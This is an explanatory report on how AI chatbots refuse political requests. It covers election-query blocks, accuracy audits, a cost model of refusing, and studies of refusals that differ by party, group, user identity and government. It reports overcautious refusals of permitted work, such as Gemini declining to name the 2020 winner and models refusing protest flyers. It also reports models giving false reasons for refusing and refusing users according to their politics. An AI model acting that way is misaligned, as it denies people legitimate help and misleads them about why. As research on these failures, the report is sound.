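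Of the kinds of help users lose, help with writing is the hardest to replace, and people often want it. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) sorts political conversations with chatbots by the user's goal. Information seeking, writing and document processing make up 89.5% of users' messages. Much of this is paperwork for public institutions and has little to do with elections. When a chatbot refuses to help with a letter, a confident writer spends an extra half hour on it, but someone who struggles with official language may never send it.

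### The chatbots that wouldn't say who won in 2020

In 2024, WIRED asked Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot who won the 2020 US presidential election. Gemini replied that it was still learning how to answer, and Copilot said it couldn't respond to the topic and suggested searching Bing. Neither would say whether Joe Biden had won. ChatGPT, Llama and Claude all named Biden as the winner. According to PJ Media's *Google and Microsoft Chatbots Can't Answer 'Who Won the 2020 Election?'*, a commentary on WIRED's report, Gemini and Copilot wouldn't answer questions about any election anywhere, including the first US election.

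Gemini and Copilot refused to say who won an election, a settled question, because their makers had restricted the subject of elections without separating settled questions from contested ones. Google had said in March 2024 that it was limiting election queries "out of an abundance of caution". Microsoft said it might redirect some election queries to search while it improved its tools. A filter that reacts to the word "election" blocks both "Who won the last election?" and "Who should win the next election?"

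The companies had reason to be cautious. According to AP's *Chatbots' inaccurate, misleading responses about U.S. elections*, election officials and AI researchers tested five models at Columbia University in early 2024. They rated more than half of the answers inaccurate and 40% harmful. When they asked where to vote in a mostly Black neighbourhood of Philadelphia, Gemini replied that the neighbourhood's ZIP code had no voting precinct.

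The Reuters Institute's *How generative AI chatbots responded to questions and fact-checks* shows how much information Google's restriction kept from users. In the two weeks before the UK general election of July 2024, researchers asked three chatbots 100 questions with checkable answers. Of these, 45 were about procedure and basic facts, 48 were about claims that fact-checkers had examined, and seven were about party policy. Gemini answered ten and gave one of three stock replies to the other 90, each recommending Google Search. ChatGPT answered 99 and was right 78% of the time, while Perplexity, a chatbot built around web search, answered all 100 and was right 83% of the time.

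Gemini's users therefore missed a lot of correct information, but they also avoided a fair number of errors. Of the ten answers Gemini gave, two were wrong, one was partly right and one didn't address the claim directly. Ten answers are too few to judge the model by, but they give little reason to think Google was wrong to distrust it.

Prem and Kshirsagar found that Google has since dropped Gemini's general restriction. Copilot now answers voters' questions too, but often badly in the tests described below. Both chatbots presumably name the 2020 winner today, although nobody seems to have published a retest.

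Gemini is still more guarded about recommendations than the other chatbots NPR tested. NPR posed as voters with different politics and asked five chatbots whom to vote for in New York. All five declined at first. When the supposed voter claimed to be short of time and asked for a quick list, such as the most left-leaning candidates, every chatbot except Gemini gave one.

### What voters gain from an answer

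The best evidence on how chatbot answers affect voters comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. In *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,499 British adults in the four days after the July 2024 election. Among those who used chatbots, 32% had asked about current affairs or politics in the previous four weeks, equivalent to 13% of eligible voters. Of those who had asked, 89% found the chatbot useful and 87% found it accurate.

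The researchers also ran randomised trials with 2,858 other people to test whether this trust was justified. In the main trial, 1,147 participants rated their agreement with true and false statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19 policy. Each participant then researched two of the four topics, chosen at random, and rated the statements again. About half used a chatbot (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or a Mistral model) and the rest used a search engine. The two topics each participant hadn't researched served as the comparison.

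On the topics they researched, both groups came to believe true statements more and false ones less, by similar amounts. The chatbot users were slightly quicker, averaging 17.9 minutes against the other group's 19.8. In the other trials, instructing GPT-4o to be persuasive or to flatter the user's existing beliefs made no detectable difference.

The paper describes the two gains as equal, which is a little stronger than its statistics support. In its model, researching a topic had an effect of 0.26, and using a chatbot instead of search changed that effect by 0.02 (95% interval −0.09 to 0.13). The researchers had decided beforehand to treat any change between −0.05 and 0.05 as negligible. The interval extends beyond that range on both sides, so the trial found no difference but can't rule out a modest one in either direction.

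American results are similar. In *AI chatbots and political learning*, Taylor and Richey randomly assigned people to ChatGPT, Google Search or no help on crime rates and vaccine safety. People who used ChatGPT learned more than those with no help, but not substantively more than those who used Google.

This is partly good news for developers who decline, because someone who is refused and then searches properly loses two minutes but ends up about as well informed. People who give up, though, learn nothing. The trials can't show how common each outcome is, because none of their chatbots was set up to refuse and the researchers told people to search. The British trial also covered only four issues and used 2024 models that mostly lacked web search. The UK AI Security Institute's *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?* warns that newer models may give different results.

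Answers may affect people's motivation and attitudes as well as their knowledge. *A nonpartisan source-grounded AI voter guide is perceived as trustworthy* (2026) describes an experiment with 2,474 eligible voters in California and Texas that tested a chatbot built for the 2024 election. People who used it reported a stronger intention to vote and warmer feelings towards the other party's supporters. These results are self-reported, and many people who intend to vote don't end up voting.

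### How many people ask

Estimates of how many people ask chatbots about politics range from 9% to about 40%, largely because surveys measure different things. A National Conference on Citizenship survey, described in UA.News' *Nearly 40% of chatbot responses about elections contained errors*, found that two in five Americans have used AI tools to look up candidates or ballot questions. A poll described in Anchor Change's *Voters are using AI to fact check* found that 9% of US voters had ever used AI to learn about politics or make a decision as a voter.

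Sources also disagree about what Pew's 42% figure measures. Prem and Kshirsagar describe it as the share of all American adults who search for information with chatbots, while NPR describes it as the share of chatbot users who do. About half of adults use chatbots, so NPR's version would mean roughly 21% of adults. Neither version is specifically about politics.

Fewer people ask for help with the vote itself. In *Chatbot Voting Advice Could Help and Harm Voters. Let's Regulate Accordingly*, Erikson (2026) reports that nearly 5% of voters had used a chatbot to decide how to vote before the UK local elections of May 2026, and that one in ten Dutch citizens planned to do so before their 2025 parliamentary election. The wording of a question matters even within one survey. When Luettgau and colleagues asked all their respondents which sources they had used for political news, 9% picked chatbots,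 while 13% reported asking one about politics.

### What wrong answers cost

People who defend declining to answer reply that a wrong answer can be worse than none. A voter who gets no answer about a deadline knows they still have to check it, while one who gets the wrong date has no reason to. In a test before the 2026 midterms, Gemini 3.6 Flash gave 3 November as the last day to request a postal ballot in Pennsylvania, a week after the real deadline.

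Innovating for the Public Good's *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (2026) reports the largest of these tests. The nonprofit commissioned the consultancy Dewey Digital to question seven services: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two Google search features. The prompts were copied word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions and covered every candidate in 63 competitive races. Dewey Digital had collected 151,872 answers by late October, and it drew an October sample from them to check for errors.

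Forum AI, a company that evaluates AI models, ran two studies. In the first, it asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about the news, according to The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms*. Forum AI graded the answers with its own model, built with advice from foreign-policy experts. The second study covered eight models and came out the day before the vote. Infobae's *Casi el 40% de las respuestas de chatbots sobre las elecciones* (2026) points out that the press coverage didn't give the second study's number of questions or scoring method.

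Three other groups ran smaller tests. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue asked six models about voting in ten US states, in English and Spanish, according to Factchequeado's *¡Ojo! No es buena idea preguntarle sobre las elecciones de Estados Unidos* (2026). The British think tank Demos asked five services 75 questions about Scotland's 2026 election, according to the technology site Digital Trends. CyberScoop reported that the States United Democracy Center, an American nonprofit, tested ChatGPT and Google's AI search in two rounds.

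| Study | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Innovating for the Public Good, October 2026 | 13.9% of answers on voting logistics outdated or inaccurate; 5.9% could mislead a voter | Innovating for the Public Good |
| Forum AI, May 2026 | nearly 36% of election answers contained a factual error | The Straits Times |
| Forum AI, November 2026 | nearly 40% contained a factual error | Infobae |
| Institute for Strategic Dialogue, June 2026 | 29% of basic voting questions got inaccurate, incomplete or outdated answers | Factchequeado |
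| Demos, Scotland, 2026 | 34.1% contained a factual error | Digital Trends |
| States United, 2025 | 6.9% (Google) and 8.2% (ChatGPT) contained a factual error | CyberScoop |
| States United, 2026 | no errors from either, in three states | CyberScoop |

These rates are far apart partly because the studies count different things. An answer with at least one factual error may still get the voter to the right place on the right day. The 5.9% is more useful than the 13.9% because it covers only answers that could make someone miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. Length probably matters too, since a longer answer has more room for a mistake. In the Princeton audit, ChatGPT's election answers averaged 731 words before the vote.

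Accuracy also varies widely by product. In the October study, about a third of Claude's answers to voting questions were inaccurate or out of date, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. Anthropic questioned Claude's figure because some of the testing used the API, but the nonprofit stood by it. Microsoft said it had improved how Copilot handles election questions. After Forum AI's May study, Anthropic said it would welcome a chance to review the underlying data, which is a fair request because Forum AI scores the products it studies with its own model.

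Chatbots do better on some political questions than on deadlines. The Brennan Center for Justice, an American policy institute, found that leading chatbots rejected common conspiracy theories about vote rigging even when users kept insisting they were true, according to UA.News. Forum AI's November study found more errors about how to vote than about candidates, but it also found hundreds of statements that chatbots had wrongly attributed to candidates, officials and observers.

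Chatbots can also give poor advice on whom to vote for. The Civil Liberties Union for Europe (Liberties) wrote five fictional voter profiles based on the five parties with national lists in Hungary's 2026 election, and repeatedly asked ChatGPT and Gemini which party suited each voter. ChatGPT failed to recommend the opposition party Tisza in 90% of tests with a detailed profile written to match that party. Across both chatbots, 96% of responses included at least one party that wasn't on the ballot. Liberties found no sign that anyone had engineered these responses and didn't claim that they affected the election result. Tisza had grown quickly since 2024, so gaps in the training data may partly explain the responses.

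The Hungarian results are a good argument against using chatbots to match voters to parties, but a weaker one against having them describe the parties' proposals, which they can do without recommending a party.

Little has appeared on accuracy since the November election. Innovating for the Public Good planned a final report covering more than 300,000 answers, so its October figures are provisional. The Princeton follow-up measured political slant and sources but didn't check facts. It found that ChatGPT's answers about the election cited an average of 5.9 websites after the vote, down from 7.3 before it.

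### Comparing the two costs

Suppose a share *e* of a chatbot's answers are misleading. A good answer brings the user a benefit *b*, a misleading one does harm *h*, and whatever the user does after a refusal is worth *f*. Answering is then better than declining, on average, when

(1 − *e*)*b* − *eh* > *f*

The left side is the expected value of answering. This example uses *e* = 0.059 from the October study and sets *b* = 1, so benefits and harms are measured relative to the benefit of one good answer. No study has measured *f*, so the example assumes 0.6, meaning that a refused user ends up on average with 60% of the benefit of a good answer. The condition becomes 0.941 − 0.059*h* > 0.6, or *h* < 5.8. With these values, declining is the better policy only if a misleading answer does nearly six times as much harm as a good answer does good.

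The threshold is sensitive to both of the other numbers. Each cell below gives the value of *h* above which declining wins.

| Misleading answers (*e*) | *f* = 0.2 | *f* = 0.6 | *f* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.9% | 12.6 | 5.8 | 0.7 |
| 13.9% | 4.8 | 1.9 | declining always wins |
| one in three | 1.4 | 0.2 | declining always wins |

The lower two rows use the rates of outdated or inaccurate answers for all seven services and for Claude. They overstate how often answers mislead, because they treat every such answer as misleading. The top row errs slightly in the other direction, because it gives full credit to answers that are inaccurate but harmless. Even so, the table shows that one rule for all products makes little sense. A chatbot should probably send people elsewhere if it gets a third of voting questions wrong, but not if it draws on current official data.

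The harm also depends on what the user asked. A wrong registration deadline can keep someone from voting, while the right one is often something they would have found out anyway, so *h* could easily be more than six times *b*. Claude confused Don Davis, a North Carolina congressman, with someone else and described him as a former school superintendent, but that error is likely to change few votes. A slightly muddled account of the arguments about the minimum wage does even less harm. By this reckoning, the risk of error is a stronger reason to decline settled questions about procedure than contested questions about policy, because mistakes about procedure do more harm and good official sources exist.

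Local candidates are a hard case because, as Erikson notes, chatbots have less data on them. They get less coverage and often have less detailed platforms. For the same reasons, the user's other sources also have little information about them, so *e* is high and *f* is low together. The formula also leaves out a chatbot's influence on the user's opinions, which experiments suggest does occur.

### What happens after a refusal

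Treating *f* as a fixed number hides an assumption, which is that the user's next source is safe. Suppose a share *p* of refused users keep looking, and the source they turn to misleads at a rate *s*. Then

*f* = *p*[(1 − *s*)*b* − *sh*]

If that source is as error-prone as the chatbot (*s* = *e*), then *f* is *p* times the value of the chatbot's answer. Refusing then leaves users worse off, as long as the answer does more good than harm on average and some users give up. Refusing protects users only if they go on to a more reliable source. If the next source is never wrong, *f* = *pb*, so the 0.6 above would mean that six in ten refused users go on to find the right answer.

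Google Search, where Gemini sent its users in 2024, isn't obviously more reliable than a chatbot. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), produced with NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, found that search results failed more often than chatbots did. A set of search results failed if the relevant links on the first page offered only false information. The test covered propaganda rather than voting procedure, and a search for a polling place may well turn up the county's own page.

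A link to an official source is a better fallback. For questions about voting procedure, it could remove most of the loss if it leads to the right page and the user opens it. There is little evidence on how often both happen. In 2024, ChatGPT directed about a million people who had asked about voting to CanIVote.org, a voter-information site, according to OpenAI figures in Yeniçağ's *ChatGPT, ABD seçimlerinde tam not aldı*. That figure counts referrals, so it doesn't show how many people opened the link or found what they needed. Researchers don't seem to have measured what users do after a political refusal.

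When AI services give users links instead of answers, the links are often poor. States United Democracy Center's *AI and Elections* reports that in early February 2026, Google's AI search began replacing its written summaries with lists of links, apparently more often for election queries than for others. The lists came with no guidance and didn't consistently point to official state sites. Over the whole study, the AI services directed voters to those sites less than half the time.

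Innovating for the Public Good tested Spanish versions of four questions in Arizona, Nevada and Texas, and 32% of the voting questions produced a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14% in English. When the Spanish answers cited official sources, only 15% of the citations led to a page in Spanish, so most were of little use to people who read only Spanish.

Putting the official information in the reply, with the link beside it, avoids much of this. According to OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), ChatGPT does this for the midterms, showing registration rules, deadlines and voting locations across languages. The data come from Democracy Works, which compiles them with state and local officials. This approach lowers *e* without giving up *b*, so where good official data exist, it should beat both an unaided answer and a refusal with a link. The University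 of Maryland's *VIOLETS*, a randomised trial planned around the November election in Montgomery County, Maryland, should provide some direct evidence, since it tests a chatbot that draws on official local sources.

Links help less with the other kinds of request. A candidate's website can give that candidate's positions but not a fair comparison with an opponent's. A user who wanted help writing to a senator would still have to write the letter without help.

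## Unequal refusals across parties, groups and governments

Refusals create a further problem if a chatbot refuses one party's supporters more often than the other's, because it then helps one side more. Neither a user's own conversations nor an average refusal rate shows this difference.

### Three models that each refuse 5%

Suppose a researcher writes 100 pairs of prompts, each with a left-wing and a right-wing version, and gives all 200 prompts to three models. Each model refuses ten prompts, or 5%. Model A refuses both prompts in five pairs. Model B refuses five left-wing and five right-wing prompts, all from different pairs. Model C refuses one left-wing and nine right-wing prompts, also all from different pairs.

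| Model | Left-wing requests refused | Right-wing requests refused | Gap | Mismatched pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 of 100 | 5 of 100 | 0 points | 0 |
| B | 5 of 100 | 5 of 100 | 0 points | 10 |
| C | 1 of 100 | 9 of 100 | 8 points | 10 |

The gap is the difference between the two sides' refusal rates. A pair is mismatched if the model refuses one half and answers the other. The gap alone can't distinguish A from B, although comparing the halves of each pair would reveal a double standard in one in ten of B's pairs and none of A's. B may also be biased on individual subjects, for example against the right on guns and against the left on abortion, with the biases cancelling out in the total. The number of mismatched pairs alone can't distinguish B from C, but the gap can never exceed the share of pairs that are mismatched.

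Could C's nine-to-one split be luck? An exact test answers this by looking only at the mismatched pairs, since the other 90 favour neither side. If the model has no preference, each mismatched pair is like a coin toss. Ten tosses can come out in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 equally likely ways. Ten of those have exactly nine heads and one has ten heads, and doubling the total allows for an equally lopsided result in the other direction:

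*p* = 2 × (10 + 1) / 1,024 ≈ 0.02

An unbiased model with ten mismatched pairs would produce a split at least as lopsided as nine to one about 2% of the time, which most researchers would accept as evidence of bias. This calculation is the exact form of McNemar's test. An eight-to-two split is much weaker evidence (*p* ≈ 0.11).

The test needs at least six mismatched pairs to get below the usual threshold of 0.05. Even if all the mismatches go the same way, five give *p* ≈ 0.06, while six give *p* ≈ 0.03. It would take about 300 pairs to get six refusals from a model that refuses 1% of requests. The test also assumes that the pairs are independent, and nine prompts about abortion probably aren't. Anthropic has enough paired prompts for such a test, but an overall figure like the 9% for Llama 4 Maverick could result from any of the three patterns.

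### What a screenshot can show

Most public accusations of unequal refusal rest on a single pair of prompts. In early 2023, users circulated screenshots in which ChatGPT declined to write a poem admiring Donald Trump and then wrote one admiring Joe Biden. In a later pair, which Elon Musk endorsed with the word "True", ChatGPT refused to convince the user to vote for Trump but made a detailed case for Kamala Harris. Livemint's *Did ChatGPT convince users to vote for Kamala Harris?* reports that another user then got an answer to a similar Trump prompt, though Livemint hadn't verified the screenshots.

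On 12 September 2026, Erica Knight, a conservative publicist who advises the FBI director, Kash Patel, reported a similar result. She asked ChatGPT to improve a promotional post about Vice President JD Vance. ChatGPT offered a neutral, sourced version and said it couldn't strengthen a political endorsement or assess Vance's suitability for president. But when she submitted a post about Gavin Newsom, the Democratic governor of California, ChatGPT rewrote it and called him a formidable presidential candidate for 2028.

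The conservative Western Journal's *Watch as AI Model Refuses Request to Help JD Vance* (2026) gives ChatGPT's replies but neither of Knight's original posts, so readers can't tell whether the two posts matched or whether only one asked for a judgement of fitness for office. OpenAI doesn't appear to have responded publicly.

An authentic screenshot shows that a product refused a request at least once, which can be enough to identify a mistake. Under OpenAI's rules, the model should write one-sided arguments for users who ask for them, so the Vance refusal looks wrong however it handled the Newsom request. But one screenshot can't show how often the refusal occurs, and it may leave out earlier messages, the user's saved memories or the version of the model.

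Chance alone would also produce many screenshots of unequal refusals. Suppose a model with no bias refuses 5% of requests at random, and 1,000 people each try one Trump request and one Biden request. About 48 of them (0.05 × 0.95, or 4.75%) would see the Trump request refused and the Biden request answered, and about 48 others would see the reverse. If only the first group posts its results, the public sees about 48 cases that look like bias against Trump and none that look like bias against Biden.

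Knight could easily turn her comparison into a proper test by publishing the two prompts, changing only the names, turning memory off and running each prompt 20 times in new chats. If ChatGPT then refused the Vance prompt every time and never refused the Newsom prompt, chance would no longer plausibly explain the difference. A general claim about Republicans and Democrats would require testing many more pairs of politicians.

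### Meta's claims for Llama 4

When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it promoted the model's low rate of unequal refusals. It said that leading models had historically leaned left on debated subjects. Meta reported that Llama 4 refused less than 2% of debated political and social questions, down from 7% for Llama 3.3, and that less than 1% of its responses to a set of such questions were unequal refusals. The New Republic's *Trusting Chatbots With Our Ballots (at the Worst Possible Moment)* (2026), an opinion piece in a left-leaning magazine, describes the announcement as an early surrender to conservative pressure.

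If Meta's 1% is a share of paired questions, the refusal rates for the two sides can differ by at most one percentage point on that set. That gap would be small in absolute terms, but with an average refusal rate of 2%, Llama 4 could still have refused 2.5% of one side's questions and 1.5% of the other's. In its announcement, Meta didn't say which side's questions Llama 4 refused more often, and it didn't include the questions.

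Outside measurements give the claim mixed support. Anthropic measured a 9% refusal rate for Llama 4 Maverick, several times Meta's figure, but many of Anthropic's prompts ask for essays and arguments, which a model may refuse more readily than questions. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) found a large inequality between governments. Llama 4 Maverick refused 30% of requests for protest flyers and satirical poems about the governments of five repressive countries or territories, but none of those about five free ones, including the United States. The Board is an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions. Meta funds it through a trust but had no role in the research.

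Meta's American critics cared most about whether Llama 4 refuses the left and the right equally. Neither of these results contradicts Meta on that point, and nobody outside Meta seems to have published a test of it.

### Which groups a model will insult

Whether a model refuses can also depend on which group a request is about. In *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, Khorramrouz and Levy (2025) wrote 800 templates for demeaning requests, such as one for a blog post arguing that a group is unworthy of education and healthcare. They filled in each template with 41 groups defined by gender, sexual orientation, religion or nationality, and gave the resulting 32,800 prompts to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B. These models were already old when the study appeared at a computational linguistics conference in July 2026.

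Among the religions, GPT-4o, Gemini and Llama all refused requests about Jews and Muslims most often and about Taoists least often. Mexicans were among the three most refused nationalities in every model, while Americans, Canadians and the French were consistently among the least refused. Gemini and Llama complied least with requests to insult transgender people and most with requests to insult men or women in general. GPT-4o showed no statistically significant difference by gender, the only such case in the study. The models refused requests about a nationality or religion more often when the researchers added that the target was transgender.

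In this study, a refusal protects the group and disadvantages only the person who wants the insult, whereas the refusal in the Vance case disadvantages Vance's supporters. A high refusal rate can therefore mean that a group is treated better or worse, depending on whether the request would harm or help it.

Developers could defend some of these differences, since text that demeans a persecuted minority may do more harm than the same text about Canadians. This defence is weaker for differences between models, because an insult to Iranians presumably does the same harm whichever model writes it. GPT-4o was especially protective of the Chinese and Iranians, Llama of Ethiopians and the Congolese, and Gemini of Ethiopians, Turks and Indians.

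### Refusals that depend on who is asking

*ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans* (Li, Chen and Saphra, 2024) tested whether GPT-3.5 refused the same requests more often for some users than for others. Each conversation began with a short autobiography of the user, followed by a request that the model refused only some of the time. Some users described themselves as conservative or liberal, while others mentioned their age, gender, ethnicity or favourite American football team. GPT-4o labelled the replies to more than 225,000 requests, counting changes of subject as refusals.

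| | Conservative user | Liberal user |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative-leaning request refused | 44% | 76% |
| Liberal-leaning request refused | 68% | 40% |

When the two kinds of request are weighted equally, the average refusal rate is 56% for the conservative user and 58% for the liberal user, but each was refused much more often when asking for an argument for the other side. Li and colleagues call this sycophancy, the tendency of a model to go along with the views a user expresses. These refusals would be a serious problem for anyone who wanted to understand an opponent's case.

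Differences in content can't explain a gap across a row of the table, where the requests are identical, but they could explain a gap down a column, where the conservative and liberal requests were about different things. Averaged over the rows, ChatGPT refused 60% of conservative requests and 54% of liberal ones. This six-point gap isn't necessarily bias against the right, because some of the right-leaning requests may have asked for false claims, such as arguments denying climate change, and ChatGPT could have refused them for that reason.

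The model also appeared to guess users' politics from other details. Li and colleagues measured this by comparing patterns of refusal. For each persona *q*, they listed the refusal rates for all the requests, *r_q*, and correlated the list with the average lists for conservative personas, *r_C*, and liberal personas, *r_L*:

guardrail conservatism of *q* = corr(*r_q*, *r_C*) − corr(*r_q*, *r_L*)

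They then averaged the score over the personas in each group. A positive score means ChatGPT refused that group the same things it refused self-described conservatives. Older personas scored as more conservative than younger ones, and white personas as more conservative than Black ones. Fans of football teams with more Republican supporters also tended to score higher (correlation 0.42). Fans of the Los Angeles Chargers got more refusals across all types of request.

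Some differences had no obvious political explanation. Asian-American personas got the most refusals for every type of request, and women got more than men when they asked for dangerous or illegal information. These results are weaker evidence than the political ones because each identity had only five personas, and ChatGPT wrote them. For instance, the Asian-American biographies always named the country the family came from, while the white ones often didn't. Li and colleagues also kept only requests that the model refused for some personas and not others, so the refusal rates are far higher than ordinary users would have seen.

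GPT-3.5 is no longer in use, but chatbots now remember users between conversations, so a similar effect could occur without users describing themselves in the prompt. The Princeton audits of ChatGPT around the 2026 midterms are the closest recent evidence. Participants asked each question four times, twice with memory on and twice with it off, so the researchers could compare the effect of memory with the model's ordinary variation. In the week after the election, CITP Blog reports, turning memory on changed the political slant of answers by 0.16 standard deviations more than chance would. The shift towards the user's own party was smaller, at 0.08, and was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.07). The audit measured slant and not refusals, so it doesn't show whether today's ChatGPT still refuses different requests depending on whether the user is a Democrat or a Republican.

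### Criticism of governments

The Oversight Board's test is the largest recent comparison of refusals across governments. In March 2026, the Board gave ten models seven kinds of request, each about a leader or institution in one of ten jurisdictions. It chose five permissive jurisdictions, where governments don't punish political criticism or rarely enforce the laws against it (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US), and five restrictive ones (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey). The Board made each request five times from an Australian internet address.

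Two of the requests were for critical material: a flyer for a protest, and a limerick satirising the leader or institution. On average, models refused 14% of these requests for permissive jurisdictions and 34% for restrictive ones. The Board also counted a flyer or poem as a refusal if it contained no criticism. Its report gives both rates for these eight models:

| Model | Permissive jurisdictions | Restrictive jurisdictions |
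|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

Sonnet 4.5 refused only 3% of requests in Anthropic's mostly American test. In the Board's test, it wrote all five requested flyers against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles, but none against Xi Jinping, Mohammed bin Salman or the King of Thailand. It refused one request for a flyer criticising President Erdogan of Turkey on the grounds that it couldn't make such flyers about any political figure, "regardless of country". Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick cited similar rules and applied them just as selectively. The Board points out that a model's stated reason is poor evidence of why it refused, and in these cases the stated reason was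 false.

The Oversight Board estimates that the odds of refusal were 8.6 times as high for restrictive jurisdictions as for the others, after allowing for differences between models, jurisdictions and targets. The confidence interval is wide, from 2.75 to 27.1. The study collected 13,524 replies, partly by repeating prompts, but it compares only five jurisdictions of each kind.

When the Board asked for an opinion on whether a leader had done a good job, deserved support or deserved protest, models refused 41% of the time for both restrictive and permissive jurisdictions. But they were more likely to advise against protests in restrictive jurisdictions, and 57% of those replies or their reasoning mentioned risk, compared with 12% for permissive ones. Someone in Brisbane planning a legal demonstration against the Saudi government could therefore get both a refusal to write the flyer and advice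 not to protest.

### Models made under censorship

The Board varied the government that users wanted to criticise. Pan and Xu, in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, compared models made in China with models made elsewhere. They asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, drawn from Human Rights Watch reports, blocked Wikipedia pages and events censored on Chinese social media. They put each question to most of the models in 100 separate conversations.

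When asked questions in Chinese, BaiChuan refused about 60%, DeepSeek 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The American models refused between 0% and 2.8%. The Chinese models also gave shorter answers, even when Pan and Xu left out the refusals. Some answers were false, which is worse than a refusal. One model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons. The censorship sometimes affected harmless subjects too. DeepSeek refused to give travel advice about a section of the Great Wall, possibly because rock inscriptions nearby praise Mao Zedong.

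Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) covered more countries in *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* and also looked for what models leave out. They asked 14 models from the United States, Europe, Israel, China and Russia to describe 2,371 political figures, in whichever of the UN's six official languages each model supports. They call a refusal "hard censorship" and an omission "soft censorship", but don't claim to know whether either is deliberate. Refusals made up 3.3% of the 156,486 replies.

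The refusals often concerned figures from the developer's own country. The Russian models YandexGPT and GigaChat refused most often when asked about people born in Russia, especially when prompted in Russian. DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen refused questions about people born in China most often. Gemini, with its default safety filters on, refused most often when asked about people from the United States and other developed countries. A user in any of these places might therefore find the chatbot least willing to discuss the politicians who matter most to them.

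To find omissions, Noels and colleagues identified facts that at least 80% of the models mentioned, such as an alleged war crime or a contribution to human rights. They then counted how often each model left those facts out. Baidu's Wenxiaoyan rarely refused to discuss Chinese figures but omitted a lot about them, so counting only refusals would have made it seem fairly open. Omissions are also harder for users to notice than refusals, because the answer looks complete.

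The omission results are less reliable than the refusal results. Most of the models were Western, so the 80% rule partly measures agreement with Western models. Wenxiaoyan, YandexGPT and Claude had the most omissions, but they also gave shorter answers than average, which left less room for any fact. The models reached the 80% threshold for the crimes the researchers looked for on only nine of the 57 figures born in China.

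### Why the gaps arise

At least four things could produce these gaps. The training data may contain little criticism of some governments. Developers may fear legal trouble. The requests may differ in ways that justify different treatment. Or somebody may have decided to suppress one side. More than one of these can be true at once, and some research designs separate them better than others.

| What the researcher changes | What stays the same | What the comparison tests |
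|---|---|---|
| The side, with many repeats | Wording and user | Whether the gap is chance |
| The user's identity | The request | Whether differences between requests explain the gap |
| The language | The model and question | Whether text in that language explains it |
| The user's location | The model and request | Whether local law explains it |
| The filter or hosting company | The underlying model | Whether the refusal comes from the model itself |
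| The date, before and after a new law | The developer and questions | Whether regulation explains it |

Training data probably explains part of the pattern. Ahmed and Knockel, cited by Noels and colleagues, found that Western models avoided subjects banned in China when asked in the simplified characters used on the mainland, but not in traditional characters. It is unlikely that anyone ordered the models to avoid a subject in only one script. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 47.5% of the Board's requests for critical material about Taiwan, compared with 7.5% for the other four permissive jurisdictions. Taiwan has strong protections for speech, so its laws can't explain the difference, but training text that links Taiwan with Chinese censorship might.

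Pan and Xu compared refusals in Chinese and English to test whether training data could explain the whole difference in refusal rates between Chinese and American models. All the models refused more in Chinese, as one would expect if Chinese text were partly responsible, but the difference between languages was much smaller than the difference between the two groups of models. Pan and Xu also found that the groups differed much less on 30 less sensitive subjects, and took this as evidence against a general difference in data or ability. This second test is weaker than it looks, because they chose subjects that a censored Chinese search engine still covered, and those subjects are likely to be better covered in Chinese training data too.

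Fear of the law is a reasonable explanation for refusals when a company operates in the country concerned, but it is less convincing when a user in Australia sends a request to a server in the United States. Gemini 3 Pro still responded to the Board that it couldn't violate Thailand's laws against insulting the monarchy. A model could have learned from news reports and legal texts that criticism of the Thai king is forbidden, without anyone at Google intending to enforce the ban abroad. The Board didn't vary the user's location, so it couldn't test whether users in Thailand would get more refusals than users in Australia.

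The best defence of the models is that the requests differ. Someone who hands out a flyer against the King of Thailand could go to prison, while someone who hands out one against King Charles almost certainly won't. Models generally refused flyers more often than limericks, which is consistent with concern for protesters' safety. But if the user's safety were the reason, the model could write the flyer and add a warning. It could also ask where the protest is, since the Board's users might have been planning one outside an embassy in a free country.

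Yadav, Ortu and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?*, tried to separate safety from censorship more directly. They wrote 3,600 politically sensitive prompts, some of them adapted from Chinese prompts to fit countries such as France, Russia and the United States. They then reduced each prompt to its topics and asked only "Can you answer questions about" those topics. Refusing such a harmless question is hard to justify on safety grounds. Their measure of how many refusals disappear is

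*S* = 1 − *R_c* / *R_r*

where *R_r* is the refusal rate for the original prompts and *R_c* is the rate for the harmless versions. If a model refuses 20% of the originals and 5% of the harmless versions, then *S* = 0.75, and three quarters of the refusals have gone.

Yadav and colleagues conclude that most of the seven models they tested practise some censorship. Their method is good at detecting outright refusals to discuss a subject, but less so when a model discusses the subject and evades every question. It also can't classify refusals that disappear after the rewrite, because the rewrite removes the possible harm along with the political demand.

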